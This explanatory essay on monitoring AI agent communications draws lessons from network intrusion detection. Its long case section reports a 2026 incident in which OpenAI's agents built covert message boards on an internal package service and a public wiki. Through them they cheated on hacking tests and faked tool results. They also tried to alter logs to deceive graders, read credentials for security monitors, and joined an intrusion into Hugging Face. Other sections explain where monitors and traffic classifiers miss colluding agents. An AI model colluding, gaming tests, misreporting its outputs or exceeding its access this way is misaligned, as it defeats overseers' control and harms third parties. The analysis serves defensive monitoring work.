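# Monitoring Communications Among AI Agents: Lessons from Network Intrusion Detection

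## The basics of agent traffic and intrusion detection

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions, such as running code or editing a file, as well as answer questions. An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Operators now run agents in large numbers, and those agents pass messages, files and results to one another. Almost all of this traffic is ordinary work, but a group of agents may occasionally cooperate in a way their operators did not permit. To detect this, an operator has to find the group within a large volume of innocent traffic.

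Network security has dealt with a similar problem, called intrusion detection, since about 1980. Security staff look for the few logins or connections that belong to an attacker among many legitimate ones. Much of what they learned, including what failed, is relevant to designing a monitor for agents. A monitor here means the system (software, people or both) that examines what agents exchange and raises alerts.

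### How agents affect one another

A model without tools can only suggest steps for the user to carry out, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. An agent carries out the steps itself, and some of them change things that other agents will later read. Agent traffic therefore includes every way agents can affect one another: messages, tool calls, and reads and writes on shared services.

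Agents communicate most directly by sending messages to one another. Within one company, these messages often pass through a tool that the developer supplies. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident describes training its frontier models to use such a tool. With it, a model can start a few subagents, give each a part of the task, and exchange information with them as they work.

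Agents from different companies need a common format to communicate, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and delegates a task to the first, with no human arranging the handoff. More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei has adopted it to pass jobs from its phone assistant to agents inside other apps.

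The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools, data sources and applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads indicate adoption by developers but do not measure the number of messages sent. MCP does not link agents to each other, but two agents with access to the same document store can read what the other has written there.

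Agents can communicate through any shared file or service when one leaves something there and another finds it, without either addressing the other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents turned an internal software-package service into an unsanctioned message board. Fortune (2026) reported a similar use of a largely dormant German-language programming wiki.

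A permitted channel is a path that the operator provided for agents to communicate, and any other path is unpermitted. Covert coordination means agents working together in a way that their operators did not permit and that is not openly visible to the monitor. It can happen over a permitted channel, as when two agents use the official collaboration tool to arrange, in disguised wording, to cheat on a test. An unpermitted path can also carry harmless content, such as a note that one agent leaves in a shared directory and another happens to read.

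Agents use the same skill whether or not their cooperation is permitted, which makes the monitor's job harder. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases of agents learning to use improvised channels even with the collaboration tool switched off. Often an agent had first written a note into shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the note and sometimes inferred that they were not alone. OpenAI believes the habit generalised from training with the official tool, where collaboration helped. If so, a monitor cannot treat cooperation itself as suspicious and has to judge whether the operator allowed both the cooperation and the channel used.

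### From traffic to alert

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or a computer and raises alerts on suspected attacks. A sensor produces event records, a detector examines them and raises alerts, and an analyst reviews the alerts. Paxson's *Bro* gave one of the first detailed public accounts of how to build an IDS for network traffic, and its design is still worth learning from.

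A sensor is a point that records traffic or behaviour for the monitor. Bro's sensor sat on the single 100-megabit-per-second link between a research site and the rest of the internet. The software could not study everything at that speed, so a filter discarded most packets early. For many connections, Bro kept only the control packets that open and close them. About four packets were enough to work out when a connection began, how long it lasted, which machines took part and how much data went each way. This is metadata, which covers who contacted whom, when, how often and how much, but not the content of what they exchanged.

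Next, an "event engine" turned packets into event records. If one machine asked another for a connection and got no answer within five minutes, Bro recorded a connection attempt. If the other machine accepted, Bro recorded an established connection, and if it refused, a rejected connection. The records did not label any of this activity as benign or malicious. Zeek, the current version of Bro, still works this way. For each web page request, it records the addresses involved and the page requested, but not whether the page belongs to a known malware site.

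In Bro, the detector was a set of scripts, written by the site's own staff, that decided which events deserved a notification. Because the scripts were separate from the event engine, staff could change their minds about what was suspicious without rebuilding the recording system. They could also re-examine old records. After a break-in, Paxson writes, his site would search its stored logs for damage, sometimes over several months. An agent monitor has the same reason to store plain facts ("agent 12 wrote file F at 14:03") separately from any verdict on them, since the operator may only learn later which facts mattered.

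An alert usually contains little more than basic information, so an analyst has to look up further details and determine whether anything bad happened. Triage is the process of deciding which alerts to investigate, in what order, and which to dismiss.

Sensors can monitor the network or individual hosts. Network monitoring records the traffic between machines. Paxson favoured it because his site had several thousand machines under many different administrators, and he could add a network monitor without changing any of them. Host monitoring covers what happens inside a single machine, such as running programs, system logs and changes to files. It gives much more detail but requires installing and protecting a monitor on every machine. For agents, network monitoring corresponds roughly to watching a gateway that messages and tool calls pass through, and host monitoring to reading the full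 log of one agent's run, including any reasoning it writes down before acting.

### Three styles of detection

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, sorts detection methods by what they compare events against. Most products combine several methods.

Signature detection compares each event with patterns from known attacks. NIST gives the example of an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe, both characteristic of a known piece of malware. The method is simple and very effective against attacks it has patterns for, but an attacker can evade it by renaming the file freepics2.exe. A signature detector for agents would search for the exact wording of a message from an earlier incident, and agents can reword a message far more easily than a programmer can rewrite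 malware.

Anomaly detection software observes a network for some days or weeks and builds a profile of normal activity, for instance that web browsing takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the internet border during working hours. A large departure from the profile raises an alert. This can catch attacks that nobody has described before, but it also raises false alarms. If a monthly maintenance job that moves large files did not run during the learning period, its next run will look like an attack. An intruder can also increase activity so slowly that the system absorbs it into the profile. Agents probably make false alarms more common, because each new task or model version changes what normal activity looks like.

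Specification detection checks events against a stated rule about what is allowed. NIST calls a version of it "stateful protocol analysis". In the File Transfer Protocol (FTP), for example, a user who has not yet logged in should do little beyond asking for help or supplying a username and password, so most other commands break the rule. The software needs no list of attacks and no learning period at the site, but it misses any attack made up of individually permitted actions, such as a flood of legitimate requests that overwhelms a server. An operator of agents might forbid agents on separate tasks from writing to the same directory. A note written there in breach of the rule would raise an alert regardless of its content or how its author had disguised it.

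### Measuring errors

Every detector flags some innocent cases (false positives) and misses some guilty ones (false negatives). In an invented example, a monitor examines 1,000 cases, and a later investigation determines which were guilty.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent cases | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All cases | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are misconduct, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of misconduct cases that raise an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alert, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that come from misconduct cases, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

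Precision is the fraction of alerts that are worth opening, which an analyst sees directly in each day's work. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, it depends on the base rate of misconduct as well as on the detector, and it falls steeply when misconduct is much rarer than in this table.

Many detectors give each case a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. For a single measure that does not depend on the threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random malicious case above a random benign one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0.

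The table is enough to estimate the AUROC if "alert" and "no alert" are the only two scores. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one guilty and one innocent case. The guilty case has the higher score in 80 × 855 = 68,400 of them. The two cases tie in another 20,700, and each tie counts as half by convention. The AUROC is therefore (68,400 + 10,350) / 90,000, or 0.875. That is a respectable figure, but more than a third of the detector's alerts are wrong, so an operator cannot judge from a high AUROC alone whether a monitor is usable.

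### From audit trails to Zeek

The idea of searching computer records for misuse goes back to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study for a client with several large computers. The client already kept audit trails, but it derived them from accounting data, sent most of them to its data-processing staff, and included little designed for security officers. Anderson proposed working out normal ranges for each user (time of day, length of session, amount of data read) and reporting departures from them.

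The study also ranked misusers inside the system by how hard they would be to catch. A masquerader, who logs in under someone else's name, tends to stand out because the extra activity changes that person's usual pattern. A legitimate user who abuses real permissions is harder to catch, because there may be no extra activity to find. Anderson conceded that no satisfactory statistical method would catch someone who printed Snoopy calendars or took two records too many. The clandestine user is the hardest to catch, because he gains control of the machine itself and can switch off the recording. Anderson proposed having separate components keep independent records, so that an intruder would have to suppress all of them.

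Dorothy Denning developed the approach into a general model, published in 1987, in which software compares audit records with statistical profiles of behaviour. Many later systems built on it. As organisations connected their machines to the internet, intrusion detection expanded from the logs of single computers to the traffic between them. Paxson wrote Bro in 1995 and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory deployed it the next year, according to Zeek's *History*. Bro was renamed Zeek in 2018, and some sites now run it on links a thousand times faster than the original one. Official guidance has changed more slowly. NIST published its guide in 2007 and released a draft revision in 2012, but later retired the draft because the comments it had received no longer matched the relevant technologies or threat models.

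### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Operators of agents face three of the conditions that shaped intrusion detection. Misconduct is rare. There is far more activity than people can read; OpenAI's review after the July incident covered millions of runs. The adversary also adapts. Paxson designed Bro assuming that attackers would eventually know its methods, have its source code and attack the monitor itself. OpenAI found agents trying to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to deceive the software that graded their tasks, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received. Agents can also adapt in a way that human intruders cannot, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earned a reward. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

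Intrusion detection methods fit the content of agent messages less well. Network packets follow published protocols, so software can check them against the rules. A2A standardises the outer form of an exchange, but a message inside it may hold text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, according to a developer guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. A specification detector can check the outer form but not the meaning of the text, because no published rule defines what one agent may mean by a sentence to another.

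Colluding agents also break an assumption in Bro. Paxson assumed that an attacker controlled at most one end of any connection, so the other end would behave honestly. He set aside the case where both ends are compromised, since they could then build hidden channels that are "immeasurably hard to detect". Excluding that case lost very little in his setting, but it is the central case for agents, because covert coordination needs willing parties at both ends. Colluding agents are also authorised users of the systems they misuse, so they are closer to Anderson's legitimate user than to an outside intruder.

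An operator often owns the agents it monitors, which gives it an advantage over a network defender, who cannot inspect an intruder's plans. The operator can keep complete logs of its agents' actions, read the reasoning they write down and stop them at will. OpenAI's agents were highly explicit in their written reasoning about their attempts to deceive graders. This advantage shrinks when agents belong to different organisations. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents can collaborate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. An operator can therefore usually read only its own agent's reasoning in an exchange with another company's agent.

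## The 2026 OpenAI agent message boards and the alerts they raised

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing turned an internal software service into a message board, although OpenAI had intended most of them to work in isolation. Hundreds of the agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best documented case of covert coordination among AI agents so far, because OpenAI published a dated account of its alerts and let outside researchers read many of the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI staff noticed parts of the activity several times, but 69 days passed between the first post and containment.

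### From the first post to containment

OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory, a store of software packages, so that agents in sealed test environments could install programs without going onto the internet. Many agents logged in with one shared credential. OpenAI found that the agents built the first board using this access, without exploiting any flaw. An access log would have shown a valid account reading and writing files, but probably not which agent was using it.

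| Date (2026) | Signal | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message-board post | Nobody, on OpenAI's account | Other agents find the notes and reply |
| About 26 May | Board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The July incident leaders do not learn of the board |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | On-call responders | The test run continues |
| 4–5 July | Outage, then an alert | Incident responders | OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory; tests resume on 7 July |
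| 8 July | Second message board | Nobody, on OpenAI's account | The attack on Hugging Face grows out of it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Alert on unusual identity-related calls | Security responders | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies | Containment |

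In the first post, an agent asked for a missing file. Its reasoning, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), suggests that it doubted leaving a note would work. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. Two weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the board. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

The alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, an attempt to contact many machines in turn to see which of them answer. Such sweeps are a classic sign of an intruder exploring a network. Responders traced this one to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. They also worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice.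 Perhaps the staff thought the port sweep was expected behavior in a hacking test. That would explain the sweep, but it would not settle whether agents on separate tasks were allowed to share what they found.

A week later the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and knocked it offline. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control, so they handled it as a break-in. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time that the board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Agents had a new board running the day after tests resumed. Deleting the messages had not removed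 the habit of using a board, because some of the agents had been trained while the first one was in use.

The main break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI's account includes no internal alert from those days. The alert on 19 July was set off by agents trying to take over OpenAI's own infrastructure, an effort separate from the Hugging Face attack. Responders began stopping test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Those credentials gave the agents some of the means to attack the monitor itself, which Paxson expected intruders to try.

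Connecting the two incidents required evidence from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third party and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

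### What investigators found on the second board

Wijk and two colleagues examined the second board in detail. Two of the three work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, so at most about 6% of them were on the board.

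Within three hours of the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. A reviewer who checked the service once a day would have found an active community of agents on the first check. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators could not find out why, but as far as anyone knows, detection had nothing to do with it.

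Most of the agents aimed to cheat on the test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Neither fact proves misconduct, but a reviewer could have used both to decide to look first at long runs on tasks that no model had solved.

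Agents on the board began their posts with the same two letters so that the posts would appear at the top of a listing. OpenAI collected most of the transcripts for the investigators by searching for those letters together with the board's location. Wijk and colleagues then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in those days. This search was a very simple form of signature detection. It worked very well in hindsight, but it would not have worked on 8 July because nobody had the signature yet.

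The part of Artifactory that held the board also held almost 19 million other entries. The investigators roughly estimated that over 90% of these were related to agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. Misconduct was rare among all the agents OpenAI was running, but it was so common here that a person who opened the directory would hardly have needed a detector to notice it.

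Agents also described their conduct openly in their written reasoning. One called the service "a covert mailbox among agents". Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway, while a few declined for that reason. Monitoring software could have flagged much of this reasoning, but OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests.

### How far the investigation reaches

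OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later, and only one came from before the rebuild. The public record of the first board, which staff came across in May and June, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI's handling of its alerts was also out of scope. There is independent support for the second board's numbers, but not for the account of who saw what and what they decided.

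The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the text mentions. Critics objected to the arrangement. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that they were conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings.

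The data also had gaps. The messages came from one part of Artifactory, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the service. Agents also passed some files through outside sites. Most transcripts lacked small stretches of activity. Agents had held administrator rights before OpenAI copied the message data on 20 July, so they could in principle have deleted entries. The investigators think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

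About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that an agent had faked. The agent appeared to run one command while running another, and the transcript recorded the false result. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors received, though OpenAI may mean only that nobody altered the logs afterward. That distinction makes little difference for monitoring, because an accurate record of a false output is still misleading. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the transcripts still showed how the agents had set them up.

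The investigators did not have time to read all the transcripts by hand, as there were more than a thousand and they were very long. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in model credits. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately deceived them. These problems probably affect the counts of agents and messages least, because those counts depend largely on matching text. The figure of 700 attackers and the descriptions of motive required more interpretation.

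### A second case on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, members of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, and other researchers described a separate group of agents in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. These agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web. They could read the internet, but their developers had tried to stop them from writing to it. They found a way around this and left about 18,000 posts, mostly on DSEwiki, the German programming wiki mentioned earlier, which had seen 20 edits in the previous decade. In the posts, they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The first post on the wiki dates from 24 May, and traffic jumped on 16 June.

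A moderator of the wiki was deleting the agents' pages by June, but the pages became widely known only because two researchers were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. They found the posts in late August, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The speed of the edits and their narrow focus on the kind of question that AI companies set as tests pointed to software. About half of the accounts had names suggesting OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This evidence was circumstantial, since anyone can pick a name or rent a server there. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

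The researchers also infer that OpenAI noticed the posts in June. Addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from brief activity on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 of these OpenAI-related addresses visited. The timing fits an intervention, but it would look much the same if a test had happened to end on 22 June. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which does not establish that anyone knew in June. Nolan reports that OpenAI has not said what it knew or when.

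The researchers could not see the agents' reasoning from the wiki alone, or tell whether the task was part of training or testing. Some deleted pages cannot be recovered. Outside observers of agent traffic generally face similar limits. A website's owner can see what agents post there but not who runs them or why. The operator can read the agents' reasoning but may not be watching the website. Even so, independent researchers identified several more affected sites within days (Fortune, 2026). In October, the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis and sent its servers millions of requests (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*).

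OpenAI said it had stayed silent about DSEwiki because it classified the episode differently from the Hugging Face breach. The breach had compromised two companies' security, so it went through the usual incident process and OpenAI disclosed it promptly. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI regarded the wiki activity as misalignment, a model's failure to follow human intentions, of a kind the company had already described in its research. OpenAI added that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. It then published its own on 16 September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of concerning behaviour.

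### Why the alerts did not add up

OpenAI's sensors worked and people reviewed the alerts, but those of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July concerned network scanning, a service outage and unusual use of credentials. OpenAI describes no alert in this period that was triggered by agents on separate tasks exchanging messages. People discovered the messages while investigating other problems, and they chose fixes suited to those problems, such as rebuilding an overloaded service and patching a software flaw.

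Nobody was responsible for asking whether the agents were allowed to talk to each other. An internal team knew of board activity in May, and the responders of 27 June knew of a board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to behaviour that does not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The wiki case supports this explanation, because it was labelled "misalignment" and so did not go through the process that led to disclosure of the Hugging Face breach. In ordinary intrusion detection, an analyst can often close an alert after tracing it to an authorised user doing authorised work. Tracing the activity was not enough here, because the agents' cooperation was itself unauthorised. A rule against writing to shared directories would at least have led someone to consider whether the agents were allowed to communicate.

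OpenAI's explanation gives more weight to missing safeguards. It ran these tests without the protections that its customers' agents have because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In later experiments, the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested. Some of these protections would block the hacking that the test is meant to measure, but monitors that only read an agent's reasoning could have run without changing the result.

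OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. The claim is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but it comes from a test on past data, after OpenAI had tuned the monitors to catch this sort of behaviour. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the same settings would produce. The page would also have arrived almost two weeks after responders had found a message board and let the run continue. A better detector would have helped only if the person it paged had clear instructions to stop the run, which is why OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

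## What a monitor can see, with and without encryption

The clues to the July incident came from several sensors, each of which recorded only part of what the agents did. There are six main places to put a sensor, from the network outside the agent to the calculations inside the model. Sensors further in generally record more about what an agent is doing and why, but fewer people can install them.

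| Sensor position | Records | Misses | Who can install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow records | Addresses, sizes, timing and direction of traffic | Content; which agent on a machine sent it | Anyone who runs part of the network path |
| Gateway that reads plaintext | Messages and tool calls that pass through it | Traffic that takes another route | The agents' operator, or a platform they all connect to |
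| Software that runs the agent | Prompts, tool calls and results | What a launched program does out of sight | The agent's operator |
| Logs of a shared service | Reads and writes, by account and time | Purpose; the agent behind a shared account | The service's owner |
| Written reasoning | Plans the agent writes down before acting | Anything it does not write down | The agent's operator, if the model's host supplies it |
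| Internal activations | The model's intermediate calculations | What happens outside the model | Whoever runs the model itself |

### Flow records and what encryption leaves visible

A flow record holds the metadata of one connection. Most companies encrypt the content with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard protection for web traffic, so a sensor on the network cannot read an agent's messages. Several features survive encryption:

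- Addresses, which the network needs in order to deliver packets. They often reveal the company or service at each end.
- Handshake details. Before encryption starts, the program opening the connection sends a list of the encryption methods and optional extensions it supports. Different programs send different lists, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) credits Husák and colleagues with first using the lists to identify programs.
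- Packet sizes. TLS normally adds a small constant to the length of a message, so a longer message produces a longer encrypted one.
- The timing and direction of each packet.

A classifier uses these features to predict the type of traffic. Researchers collect flows whose origin they know and label them, for example as malicious or harmless. They convert each flow into a list of numbers, and a learning algorithm learns which numbers go with which label. The trained classifier then scores each new flow.

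In *Deciphering Malware's use of TLS (without Decryption)* (2016), Anderson, Paul and McGrew tested this approach at Cisco, a maker of network equipment. Their malicious traffic came from a commercial sandbox, an isolated environment that ran each suspicious program for five minutes. Their innocent traffic came from a company network with about 500 active users. The main test used 225,740 malicious flows and 225,000 company flows.

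For each flow, they took the sizes and arrival times of the first 50 packets. They sorted the sizes into 150-byte bins and measured how often a packet in one bin directly followed a packet in another. If eight out of ten packets in the smallest bin were followed by a packet in the largest, the feature for that pair of bins would be 0.8. They did the same with the gaps between packets, and also included totals for the flow and the frequency of each byte value. Another 198 features described the handshake: 176 for the encryption methods a program might offer, 21 for the extensions it might offer, and one for the length of its key. Their classifier multiplied each feature by a weight and converted the sum into a probability that the flow was malicious.

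| Features used | Accuracy | Recall at one false alert per 10,000 true alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, sizes, timing and byte values | 98.9% | 1.3% |
| Handshake only | 98.2% | 63.8% |
| All of these | 99.6% | 92.8% |

The three sets of features give almost the same accuracy. But at the strict threshold, which allowed the combined classifier only about 21 false alerts among the 225,000 company flows, the classifier using sizes and timing without the handshake caught almost nothing.

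The handshake was useful partly because of the test set-up. The sandbox ran Windows XP, and about 40% of the malicious flows offered that system's default list of encryption methods, compared with 0.4% of the company flows. When the researchers removed these flows, recall at the strict threshold fell from 92.8% to 87.2%. In a separate test, the classifier found only 78.5% of the flows from Dridex, a malware family that varied its handshakes, but 97.9% once the researchers added a feature for servers that had signed their own certificates. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the certificate, so a passive sensor can no longer read it.

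This result suggests that colluding agents would be hard to find from flow records. Handshakes distinguish one program from another, and malware is usually a different program from a browser. But colluding agents would typically run on the same software as the honest agents beside them and send the same handshake, so the monitor would have to rely on addresses, sizes and timing.

Extra context can help a monitor detect malware in encrypted traffic. In *Identifying Encrypted Malware Traffic with Contextual Flow Data*, Anderson and McGrew (2016) linked each encrypted flow to related address lookups and to unencrypted web requests from the same machine within five minutes. This significantly improved detection at a false discovery rate of 0.00%. In *Machine Learning for Encrypted Malware Traffic Classification* (2017), they gave two main reasons why such methods had been slow to deliver in practice,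 one of which was that training labels were often wrong.

### Inferring the topic of an encrypted conversation

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each token to the user as soon as it is ready. Packet sizes then reveal the lengths of the tokens. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises earlier work in which Weiss and colleagues used this leak to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

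In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify encrypted conversations on one sensitive topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and they put each version to the model under test 100 times. For background, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They did this for 28 commercial models, recorded the encrypted responses, and trained classifiers on their sizes and timing. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic from wordings that were not in the training data.

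The classifiers' scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50% on this data. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest result for any model was 71.2%. Sizes alone were usually enough for the classification.

Nearly half the conversations in that data were about money laundering, far more than is realistic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a setting with 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, so the eavesdropper would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. At 50% recall, eight models stayed at 100% precision and the rest fell to 10.5% or lower.

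The steep drop suggests that the 100% figures are fragile. The published numbers fit a test set with about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in 2,340 is about 4.3 in 10,000. At 50% recall, the classifier would then raise 4.3 false alerts for every 0.5 true ones, which gives a precision of 10.5%, the figure reported for four of the models. On this reading, 100% means that no false alarm occurred in about 2,340 conversations, which is too few to measure a rate as low as one in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or caution that the projections are extrapolations. The study shows that topics leak through encryption, but not that someone could search a large network for a rare topic without many false alarms.

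McDonald and Bar Or also tested three countermeasures. Adding random padding to each piece of text lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9% on one version of GPT-4o mini. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8% on another version, though this removed most of the risk for most other models. Injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted random padding. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, although a score of 92.9% shows that much of the signal remains. Padding that protects users from eavesdroppers also reduces what an outside monitor can learn about agents.

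### Recognising agents and their tasks

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they alternate between calling a model and using tools. An agent that generates an image, for example, sends text, pauses, then transfers a large file. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, divided encrypted traffic into short time slices and counted the packets and bytes in each. Their classifier identified which of 50 agents a person was using (86.7% accuracy) and which of five kinds of activity the agent was doing (94.1%).

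A monitor can also recognise a group's joint task from encrypted traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) had teams of two to five agents work on tasks from ten categories, such as bargaining, coding and contract analysis. They recorded only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, not the messages between agents. A classifier identified the right category about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from a single agent, it was right 66.5% of the time when the agents all talked to one another and 78% when they worked through a central planner. However, accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on one of these arrangements and tested on the other. Real teams may reorganise themselves from task to task, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

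Neither study looked for misconduct. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 existing methods could separate malicious agent runs from harmless ones, using 3,114 runs with both traffic and session logs. All 13 had an accuracy above 90%, but a method that never raised an alert would have scored 90.4%, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs.

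Four methods caught nearly all the malicious runs that attacked a website, but none of those that wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Attacking a website involves scanning and sending many unusual requests, while the traffic from the other two kinds of run looked much like that of ordinary programming. The best method made only four errors in 209 runs, so even that traffic carries some trace of the task. But Li and colleagues drew the training and test runs from the same set of tasks, so their results do not show how well any method would handle a new kind of misconduct. Agents that plan to cheat together through a shared file would probably produce traffic more like that of the coding runs than the website attacks.

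Classifiers can also do well in a test by relying on patterns that will not hold in real use. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes these "shortcuts", in which a technical detail, such as a timestamp setting, happens to match the labels in one dataset but not elsewhere. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by testing classifiers only on connections opened by machines that had opened none in the training data. A leading classifier's score fell from 78.3 to 23.2 out of 100 on one public dataset, and from 99.1 to 75.2 on a dataset of malware traffic. Li and colleagues hid the addresses in their data, which removes the most obvious shortcut. But in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, masking addresses and similar identifiers still left familiar machines with an advantage of about 8 percentage points, down from about 32.

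Flow records have another weakness that no classifier can fix. When two agents communicate through a shared service, the records show only that each agent connected to the service, as many innocent agents also do. Agents running on the same machine may also share an address. Flow records still show who contacted what, which can help to find groups, and a network owner can collect them without anyone's cooperation. They are the only one of the six sources that an outsider can routinely get for encrypted traffic between two other parties.

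### Reading traffic at a gateway

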